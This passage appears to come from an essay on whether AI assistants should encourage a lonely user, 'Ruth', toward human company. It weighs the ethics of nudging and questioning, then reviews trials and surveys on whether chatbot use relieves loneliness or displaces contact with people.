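The proposal's second duty, to serve the user's best interests, is harder to reconcile with neutrality. Erickson proposes that agents gently challenge some of a user's impulses, and accepts that ideas of a person's interests vary between cultures. The developer would need a theory of wellbeing to decide whether solitude is against Ruth's interests. A neutral developer can therefore adopt the rule against exploiting her more easily than the duty to serve her best interests. In Erickson's example, an agent still answers questions about vaping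 but warns of the risks, which is closer to advice than to control.

Disclosure can also become useless when it is repeated too often. Koralus says a general warning that an AI may contain nudges is like the cookie notices that people dismiss without reading. Ruth would learn more from a single disclosure when she asks whether she relies on the assistant too much than from one at the bottom of every reply.

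### Asking questions instead of nudging

Koralus would prefer assistants to help people reach their own conclusions. People need help with the growing number of choices they face, but AI that steers them would leave them with less control over their lives. It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for personalised nudges, because each user sees different ones.

The alternative is modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students consider the important questions and lets them answer for themselves. Koralus says that people aim for judgements that would survive any relevant question they might later consider, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium" (erotetic means about questions). If a question helps Ruth reach such a judgement, the judgement is hers, even though someone else asked the question. She might plan to stay in because she is tired, consider whether seeing Dana would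 tire her, and conclude that it wouldn't. Or she might conclude that it would, and stay in with more confidence.

But someone still has to choose which question to ask. "What would make this a good weekend?" leaves Ruth to decide what matters. "Is there anyone you'd like to see?" makes her think about company, and "When did you last see a friend?" is close to a reproach. If the second question predictably leads more people to go out, it is a nudge. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a question-asking agent that adapted to its users. It kept each person's dominant way of thinking prominent while drawing out considerations they had neglected, so its questions changed what people thought about.

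Koralus accepts much of this. A food delivery app might ask a hurried customer whether he has seen today's most popular dish. He was going to order fish and vegetables, which he would also have chosen after careful thought. Instead he orders the popular dish because he is afraid of missing out. The question makes his choice worse by his own standards. A tutor's opinions also influence which questions a student hears, but Koralus distinguishes the tutor from the app because the tutor is trying to help the student find a view that holds up, and the student can answer differently.

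A developer could use a follow-up question to test whether an earlier one reminded users of something they cared about or pushed them. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 of 100 users choose company when asked an open question about a good weekend, and 35 do when asked "Is there anyone you'd like to see?" The developer could ask those 35 what they would give up by going out. If 33 still want to go, the question about seeing someone probably reminded them of something they cared about. If only 20 do, it mostly pushed them. Choosing a question can therefore be a nudge, but some such nudges leave people with opinions they can defend.

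The harder problem is deciding which questions are relevant. Koralus would draw them from communities that users choose to join, and would give users control over their own systems. Ruth has joined no such community, and one company chose her assistant's default, so she lacks the protection this part of the proposal depends on. Koralus also limits how much people need to question. People enjoying dinner with friends don't have to ask whether even lovelier friends are at another table. Likewise, Ruth doesn't have to justify every evening she enjoys alone.

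Timing also matters. *Reflective Computing* (2026) examined twelve AI systems, chosen as examples of tools that help with decisions and writing, and found that none signalled to users when a moment called for thought. Those that slowed users down usually forced them to pause. Ruth's assistant would be doing this too if it refused to plan her weekend until she answered a question about her friends. It could instead give her the plan and add a question she can ignore.

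### Which replies the arguments permit

Applied to Ruth's request for help with another weekend alone, the arguments give these results:

| Argument | Plan the weekend only | Ask what kind of weekend she wants | Mention the book group once | Keep raising company | Invite more talk with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose goods | Yes | Yes | Yes, as information | No | Yes, if she keeps real access to people |
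| Reflective endorsement | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can reject it | Only if she asked for reminders | Only if she would approve of it |
| Open options | Yes, though a friendship may lapse unnoticed | Yes | Yes, but Dana is more urgent | Rarely, when an option is about to close | No, if it speeds up the loss of friends |
| Loyalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, disclosing any payment or saving | No | Only with disclosure and her consent |
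| Inquiry | Yes, with an optional question | Yes, if the question isn't leading | Yes, if it helps her to judge | No | No, if it discourages her from thinking |

Only the open-options argument favours Dana over the book group. Ruth could join a group next year, but by then she may not be able to repair an old friendship. The assistant should mention Dana only if Ruth has already spoken of her with some warmth. Otherwise it can't tell whether Ruth misses the friendship or is glad it lapsed.

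If a developer doesn't profit from Ruth's solitude, none of the arguments requires its assistant to mention social activities even once. They permit a single mention and give a modest reason to make it when she may not know what is available. If she then says she would rather be alone, that reason no longer applies, and the assistant should help with the museum, the walk and the recipe for one.

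## Short-term effects of AI company on loneliness

If talking to the assistant in the evenings already makes Ruth less lonely, she has less to gain from the book group, and a developer has less reason to have the assistant suggest it. Researchers have tested whether chatbots relieve loneliness by randomly assigning people to talk to one or do something else, for between 15 minutes and four weeks. The results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. In two other trials it did no better than a diary or a word game, and in the largest trial it made people lonelier.

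### How a conversation could relieve loneliness

Ruth might feel less lonely after a chat with an AI assistant because she feels heard, meaning that the assistant seems to understand her and take her seriously. It can give that impression by responding to the details of her day, whether or not it understands anything. The conversation might also just distract her from an empty flat, as a film would. Or she might feel better for having put her worries into words. Telling her friend Dana would have the same benefit, but Dana might judge her, repeat what she said or expect her to listen in return. Ruth can tell an assistant that she cried at work without worrying about being judged.

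These explanations lead to different predictions. If chatting helps by distracting people, watching videos should work as well. If it helps through disclosure, so should writing a diary. If Ruth needs to feel heard, a warm chatbot should help more than a merely efficient one. The conclusions we can draw from a trial therefore depend on what its comparison group does.

Researchers need a comparison group because loneliness changes by itself. People who join a study during a bad week will usually feel somewhat better two weeks later, and new students gradually make friends. If researchers only measured chatbot users before and after the trial, they would attribute all of this improvement to the chatbot.

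### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots help. In April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them $3 each. For 15 minutes, participants chatted with a companion that ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts. A fifth group chatted with the same model after being told it was a person. Everyone answered a three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored from 0 to 100, just before and just after.

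| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 34 | 27 | −7 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 43 | 33 | −10 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38 | 31 | −7 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 32 | 29 | −3 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41 | 46 | +5 |

The chatbot's seven-point drop in loneliness was a 12-point benefit compared with doing nothing, a four-point benefit compared with YouTube, and no benefit compared with talking to a person. Because the benefit depends on the comparison, the maker of a companion app could accurately advertise 12 points while a critic accurately reported zero from the same experiment.

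The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is less certain than it seems. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness and videos did not, because only the chatbot's drop was statistically significant. But the YouTube group had just 37 people and its drop narrowly missed significance, so videos may well have helped about half as much. They also excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly on one confusing question, though the results held when they ignored that question. The group meant to think they were talking to a person had the largest drop, but the table includes only the 37% who believed it, and people who are enjoying a conversation may be less likely to suspect anything. The human partners were strangers typing to each other for 15 minutes, so matching them is a much lower standard than matching Dana.

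In May 2024, the researchers tested whether feeling heard explains why AI companions reduce loneliness. They gave 1,381 people one of three GPT-4 chatbots: a caring companion, a formal assistant instructed to avoid emotional responses, or an assistant that would only help with grammar, unit conversion and arithmetic. Loneliness fell by nine points with the companion and two with the formal assistant, and did not change significantly with the third chatbot. Participants' average ratings of how heard they felt were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. In the researchers' statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed.

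That analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign their feelings, so someone who cheered up for another reason might have rated the chatbot more favorably. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that disclosure and distraction alone do not explain the effect. If that is right, a general assistant's tone matters a great deal. Ruth's assistant probably sounds more like the companion than the formal assistant, so it may help her even though its developer never marketed it as a friend.

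### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a longer experiment in April 2024. For 15 minutes a day over seven days, one group talked to a GPT-4 companion that remembered earlier conversations, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt each day. The chat group had 314 people who completed the week, and the control group had 362.

The chat group's loneliness averaged 37 before a conversation and 31 after it. This six-point drop is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so small that many people might not notice it. After chatting, the group was also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days. More of the chat group dropped out (23%, against 14% of the control group). This could have made the chatbot look more helpful than it was if the people who disliked it left, but the results were similar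 when the researchers included the dropouts.

The relief doesn't seem to have built up over the week. The drop in loneliness was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same size. The chat group averaged 37 before each conversation, no lower than the control group's scores of 37, 35 and 33 on the second, third and fifth days. So people who had chatted the day before seem to have been about as lonely by the next session as people who hadn't chatted at all. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, and the researchers suggest this may be because daily questions about how participants felt seemed caring.

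The claim in the journal version is therefore limited to "momentary reductions" in loneliness. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the long-term effects need more research, and that prolonged use could be harmful if people rely on machines to replace broken social bonds.

### A fellow student, a supportive chatbot or one sentence a day

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) looked for a more lasting change. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* says they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-semester student. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in on them. The rest wrote one sentence about their day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, according to 404 Media's *Texting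 a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) gives 296 as the number of students recruited. 404 Media's figure of 300 is apparently the same number rounded.

On day 15, students who had texted a peer were about 9% less lonely than at the start, while those in the Sam and diary groups were each about 2% less lonely. For a student who began at 40 on the 20-to-80 version of the UCLA scale, that would be a drop of nearly four points with a peer and less than one with Sam. The 2% drop is no evidence that Sam relieved loneliness, since students who wrote one diary sentence a day improved just as much.

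Sam did improve students' mood, which was less negative after talking to it than after writing in the diary. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. If receiving empathy were enough to relieve loneliness, Sam should have reduced it more than they did. Li suggests that people also need to give support, which would explain why students benefited from partners who were less attentive than Sam. The messages are consistent with this, since students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other.

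But the students' partners had other advantages over Sam. Each pair had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and a fellow student can save someone a seat at a lecture or take them to a party. A third of the peer group swapped contact details at the end. The trial shows that two weeks of contact with a suitable stranger did more than two weeks with Sam, but it doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

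### Replika and word games

Researchers built the chatbot Sam for one experiment, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested the public version of Replika, in the app or on the website. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They checked participation through time-stamped screenshots, and participants completed their activity 6.6 days a week on average. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished the study, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

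The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, measured on the full 20-question UCLA scale, or in social health, measured with questions about such things as belonging to a community and enjoying time with others. The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Replika might have made them want more company, or it might have left them unsatisfied.

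People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores changed no more than other people's. Ruth might likewise believe that her assistant has made her a better friend without Dana noticing any change.

A trial this small can show no difference even when a modest one exists. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it can reliably detect only a gap of around 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is three to four and a half points on the 20-question scale. It would probably have missed a benefit as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found after each chat, and it could have missed a similar amount of harm.

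### ChatGPT every day for four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (any topic, a set personal topic such as what the participant was grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as the history of technology).

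Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can show differences between voices and topics but not whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it. Average loneliness fell by 0.02 on a scale from one to four, about as much as if one participant in six had changed one of their eight answers by one step. Time with other people fell by 0.02 on a scale from zero to five. The researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

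The first version of the results, from March 2025, reported small differences between the assigned groups. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned a voice ended up 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than those assigned text, and those assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could discuss anything. But participants chose how long to talk, and the voice they were assigned affected that choice. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Matching people by time therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, who may differ in other ways, and this loses the benefit of random assignment. In their revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

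The trial is better known for a correlation. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, but they did control for how lonely people were at the start, so the explanation can't simply be that people who were already lonely used ChatGPT more. Something that happened during the month could still explain the correlation. For example, a participant who fell out with a friend might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT for longer, and her data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made her lonely. Fang told AI Frontiers, for *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, that researchers still need to find out which causes which.

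Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those assigned to the conversations enjoyed them, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

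The researchers assigned the conversations at random, so this is much stronger evidence of harm than the correlation among ChatGPT users. The harm may still have been small, since a trial with 12,000 people can detect changes too small for any of them to notice. The control group also had no daily task, so some of the harm may have come from thinking about one's problems every day, which keeping a diary could also cause. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination and make people less inclined to call somebody or go out.

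### Why the results differ

| Trial | Chatbot | When researchers measured loneliness | Comparison | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | text-davinci-003 | Minutes after chatting | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Lower loneliness, similar to a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | GPT-4 | Minutes after chatting, each day | Daily questions only | Lower loneliness after each chat |
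| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Day 15 | A fellow student or a one-sentence diary | No better than the diary |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Days 7, 14 and 21 | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | After four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant effect of voice or topic |
| Fréget and colleagues | Participants' choice | After 28 days | Life as usual | Higher loneliness |

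The experiments in which chatbots relieved loneliness measured it within minutes of the chat. People who have just had a pleasant conversation are answering a different question from people looking back over a fortnight, even if the wording is almost the same. Both patterns appeared in Li's trial, where the same students' mood improved after talking to Sam but their loneliness did not. The simplest explanation is that a chat brings relief that mostly fades by the next day. That relief can still be worth having. If Ruth feels a little better every evening, a hedonist would count each evening as a benefit, and the only mistake would be to claim that the assistant is curing her loneliness.

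The human comparisons differed too. De Freitas and colleagues had people talk for 15 minutes with a stranger they would never hear from again. Li and colleagues paired people for two weeks with someone at the same university who was going through the same upheaval. A chatbot can match the stranger because neither conversation develops into a relationship. Most of the benefits of a new acquaintance come later, so people will tend to look no better than chatbots in a short experiment.

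Differences between the models are a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o mini was a smaller model than GPT-4, but students still received more empathy from it than from their partners. All the named models now have more capable successors, which may be better at making people feel heard but would not necessarily make them less lonely two weeks later, since Sam's advantage in empathy did not have that effect.

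Most participants also used the assistants because researchers had asked them to. De Freitas and colleagues paid $1 for each daily chat and a $15 bonus for finishing the week, while Guingrich and Graziano paid at least $110 for the three weeks. In the ChatGPT trial, 72% had never used a companion app, and average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five. Someone who chooses to talk to an assistant all evening might benefit more than a paid participant, or give up more for it. Trials of assigned use are weak evidence about such people, and comparisons between heavy and light users can't separate the assistant's effect from people's reasons for using it. Randomly asking some existing heavy users to cut down for a month would give better evidence.

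Finally, people who aren't lonely can't become much less lonely. Petrova notes that Li's students rarely felt isolated even at the start, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some of the elderly. Ruth is more like the students because she has recently moved, has colleagues, and lives near other newcomers. Messaging another newcomer for two weeks might help her more than messaging the assistant, but she would have to find that person herself, while the researchers gave each student a partner.

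## Longer-term effects on contact with people

A chat with an AI that cheers someone up in the evening could still leave them with fewer friends a year later, or with more. Few studies have followed AI users for that long, and most of those observed how people chose to use AI. Three hypotheses could explain the findings, and more than one can be true.

### Displacement, compensation and practice

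The displacement hypothesis starts from the fact that Ruth has limited free evenings, and she can't spend the same one with both the assistant and a friend. Shi and colleagues argue that habit makes this worse, because each good conversation with an AI makes the next one more likely. An assistant is available at two in the morning and is never distracted. Once Ruth is used to that, ringing a friend who might be busy may seem like more trouble than before.

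According to the compensation hypothesis, people turn to AI because they already lack company. On this view, someone who spends her evenings talking to an assistant would spend them alone if it did not exist. If this fully explains the link between AI use and loneliness, the link is not evidence that using AI makes people more or less lonely.

According to the practice hypothesis, talking to an AI makes it easier to talk to people. Ruth might rehearse an apology to Dana, or work out what to say on her first evening at the book group.

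| Hypothesis | Does loneliness lead to more AI use? | What does more AI use lead to? | What happens if people stop using AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Not necessarily | Less contact with people | More contact |
| Compensation | Yes | No change in contact | No change in contact |
| Practice | Not necessarily | More contact | Less contact, once the benefit fades |

A single survey can't show whether AI displaces human company or compensates for a lack of it, because heavy users would have less company either way. For example, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, sorted 1,090 people in China by the kinds of support they got from AI. Those who relied on it most for comfort and companionship averaged 1.8 for support received from people, compared with 3.6 for those who relied on AI least. The first group may have drifted away from friends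 who used to help them, or may never have had such friends. Heavy use alone doesn't explain the difference, since people who relied on AI mainly for information and practical help scored 3.2.

Comparing whole populations before and after chatbots arrived would not show how chatbots affect contact with people either, because people seem to have been talking less already. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

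### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Researchers can survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether loneliness or social chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one survey, and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

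Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. Using a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, they found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. Using a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

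Compensation has firmer support here than displacement because loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures. Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but answers to a single question are also more easily swayed by a passing mood. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

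As with heavy use in the four-week ChatGPT trial, something else could have caused both the chatbot use and the later isolation. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, but depression, for example, can set in without one. They also asked participants about feeling isolated, so those who felt more isolated may have been seeing their friends as often as before but getting less out of it.

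Some longer-term evidence is more favourable to chatbots. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes research which found that talking to Replika eased loneliness among severely lonely college students in China after one, three and five months. People who are that lonely may have little human contact for a chatbot to replace. But their loneliness could have eased without their meeting anyone, so the result is not evidence that practising with a chatbot led to friendships.

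### Whether AI company is worse for people with few friends

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used the companion app Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, though 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "companion". Those who used it mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point wellbeing scale than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons.

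People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. Someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average was about three percentage points more likely to do so.

If AI companionship did more harm to people with few friends, a developer would have a reason to aim encouragement at them. In the abstract of an early version of their study, Zhang and colleagues said that companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, particularly among people who lacked strong human support. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that intense use by people with small social networks was associated with poor wellbeing. The revised paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026,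 doesn't support either claim.

In the revised paper, the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and other users changed by an estimated 0.07 points for each standard deviation of network size, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that network size made no meaningful difference, but their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest difference is still possible.

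The results on intense use contradict the university's summary. For users with average-sized networks, each extra standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing 0.25 points higher. The figure was 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. People with small networks had lower wellbeing overall, but the heavy users among them had higher wellbeing than the light users. This doesn't mean that heavy use helped them. The intensity scale also asked whether people were proud of using chatbots and would miss them, so it may partly measure how much they enjoyed the app.

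Companionship users were an exception, since intensive users among them were no better off than light users. Companionship users who found it easier to confide in chatbots also had lower wellbeing. Displacement could explain both results, but so could compensation, because unhappy people may be the most likely to seek a companion and tell it their troubles.

### The same app a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart, to see how they had changed. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, which also asked how much time they had spent with other people in person each day over the past week.

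People who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with others (β = −0.17). This means that someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. The figures were similar for using chatbots as companions (−0.14) and for confiding in them (−0.15). Participants who spent more time with people had higher wellbeing, with a β of about 0.14. Multiplying the two links gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the association between chatbot use and wellbeing that runs through time with people:

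$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

Through this route, a large difference in chatbot use was associated with a difference in wellbeing of a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is too small for anyone to notice. Even that may be an overestimate, because the wellbeing scale included questions about loneliness, belonging and support from others, which partly measure how much company people have.

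Zhang and colleagues say that lower contact with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but their own estimates suggest that it explains only about a quarter of the link. For intensity, the direct effect was −0.06, three times as large as the indirect effect through contact. The direct effect narrowly missed statistical significance, but this does not show that it is zero.

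A more serious problem is that the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, and had not asked about time with people a year earlier. They therefore can't tell whether chatbot use rose before contact fell, or whether people who saw little of others had always done so.

Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link to wellbeing in the second. The researchers also simulated how intensively people might have used chatbots between the surveys, and the link with wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. This is consistent with unhappiness partly driving current use, but also with only recent use affecting wellbeing.

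Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return. Most probably dropped out for reasons unrelated to chatbots, since 60% of the original group had stopped using the website that recruited them. But heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for what happened to people during the year. If users who made new friends lost interest in the app and in surveys about it, the follow-up would have missed some of the best outcomes.

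The follow-up is consistent with displacement, in which time with an assistant replaces time with people. But compensation, in which people turn to an assistant because they have less contact with others, could account for almost all of the result. Heavier users saw less of other people on average, so the follow-up offers little support for the idea that using an assistant typically serves as practice for socializing.

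### Two weeks without AI

Experiments that take AI away from randomly chosen users give better evidence of its effects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

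People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.1 standard deviations, or at most about one point on the 20-to-80 version of the UCLA scale. They also met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and interacted with more people each day. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their mood or general wellbeing. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

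This is the strongest evidence for displacement, and it came from people who rarely used AI for company. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the trial, some of them asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. Ruth could lose contact with people in the same way without confiding in her assistant. If she asks it how to claim her expenses, she doesn't ask the colleague at the next desk, who might have suggested lunch. An assistant that mentions other people only when she talks about being alone would do nothing about this.

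The time people had spent with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. Loneliness fell more among those who had been using ChatGPT for longer, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it.

But the effect may have had other causes. Only 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which might have happened after giving up any absorbing website. Participants also knew what they had given up, and those who expected their social lives to improve may have made more effort or remembered more conversations. The two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group earned less than $6.

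More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), and about a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts. But they recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Losing a chatbot might be much harder for someone who has no other confidant.

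Compensation could still explain why many lonely people start using AI. But compensation alone would leave their contact with others unchanged when they stopped, so it doesn't explain what happened to these users.

### Whom people would choose to confide in

People may begin to prefer confiding in AI before they see any less of their friends. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3 percentage points and preference for AI rose by 11.6 points.

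| Assigned topic | Would choose a human, before and after | Would choose an AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Anything | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

For personal topics, the relative changes would be a 12% fall and a 37% rise. The shares add up to more than 100% because participants could choose both a human and an AI, so someone who became willing to confide in an AI had not necessarily become less willing to confide in people.

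Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with ChatGPT changed whom people said they would confide in. It is weaker evidence of a change in behavior, since Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned topic on contact with people in the same trial. The change in preferences may be an early stage of displacement or may never affect behavior much. At the end, nearly three-quarters of the personal-topic group would still have chosen a human.

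Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of a single conversation. In two experiments, they asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their answer. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the main analysis covers 944 people.

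People who had chosen AI and got it rated their conversations more highly than people who talked to a human, but those who had wanted a human and got AI generally did not. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so people's expectations seem to explain the difference. Trials that assign everyone a chatbot may therefore understate how much people who seek one out like talking to it.

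Afterwards, 70% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Even those who had wanted a human were more likely to choose AI next time if they had been given it. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again.

But the choices people made before the conversation suggest that most of the 24-point gap came from the human conversations. Among people assigned to AI, 68% had already wanted AI, so the group's preference barely moved. Among people assigned to a human, 62% had wanted AI, and only 46% still preferred it afterwards. This group also found their partners much less judgemental than they had expected. The questions before and after differed slightly in wording, and some people may have asked for whichever partner they hadn't had. Still, if people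 avoid each other partly because they expect to be judged, a five-minute conversation with a stranger may make some of them more willing to talk to people.

### Practising with an assistant

An assistant might also help someone start a conversation with another person. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026), who asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. Chatbots are often more supportive than people, but this did not affect how participants rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

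This supports the practice hypothesis, but only for rehearsing a particular conversation that someone already needed to have. The comparison group did not prepare at all, so making notes or talking to a friend might have worked just as well. It also doesn't show that months of ordinary chatting make people more sociable. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant change in social health after three weeks with Replika.

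The same assistant could therefore displace contact with people or make it easier, depending on how someone uses it. Ruth may feel less need to ring Dana if she tells the assistant every evening how much she misses her, but she may be more likely to ring if she spends ten minutes using it to work out how to start the call.

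## Whether suggestions to contact people work

Rehearsing with an AI helped people who already had a particular conversation in mind. More has to go right for encouragement to work, because the user hasn't asked for it and may not have thought of anyone to contact. To help Ruth, the assistant has to notice that she would welcome company, raise the subject at a good moment and word the suggestion well. Ruth then has to take it seriously and contact someone, and the contact has to go well enough to leave her better off.

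The chance that all six steps succeed is the product of their separate chances, each counted only among the cases that got that far:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 26% of the time, and perfecting the wording would raise that to just 33%. Failure is also more harmful at some steps than at others. Ruth is no worse off if the assistant doesn't notice that she wants company, but she may be worse off if she finds the courage to ring Dana and Dana hangs up.

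Nobody seems to have followed an assistant's users through all six steps. Wei, Xie and colleagues reviewed research on general-purpose chatbots and found that none of the included studies measured whether people sought help or moved from a chatbot to human support. The evidence on the six steps therefore comes from different groups of people and different kinds of study.

### Noticing the need and choosing the moment

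*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a survey by Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), suggests that people who confide in an assistant every night often have someone else to confide in. The survey covered 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently had mental health problems. About half had had suicidal thoughts during that year, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Most people who chat to an assistant after work are probably in much less distress.

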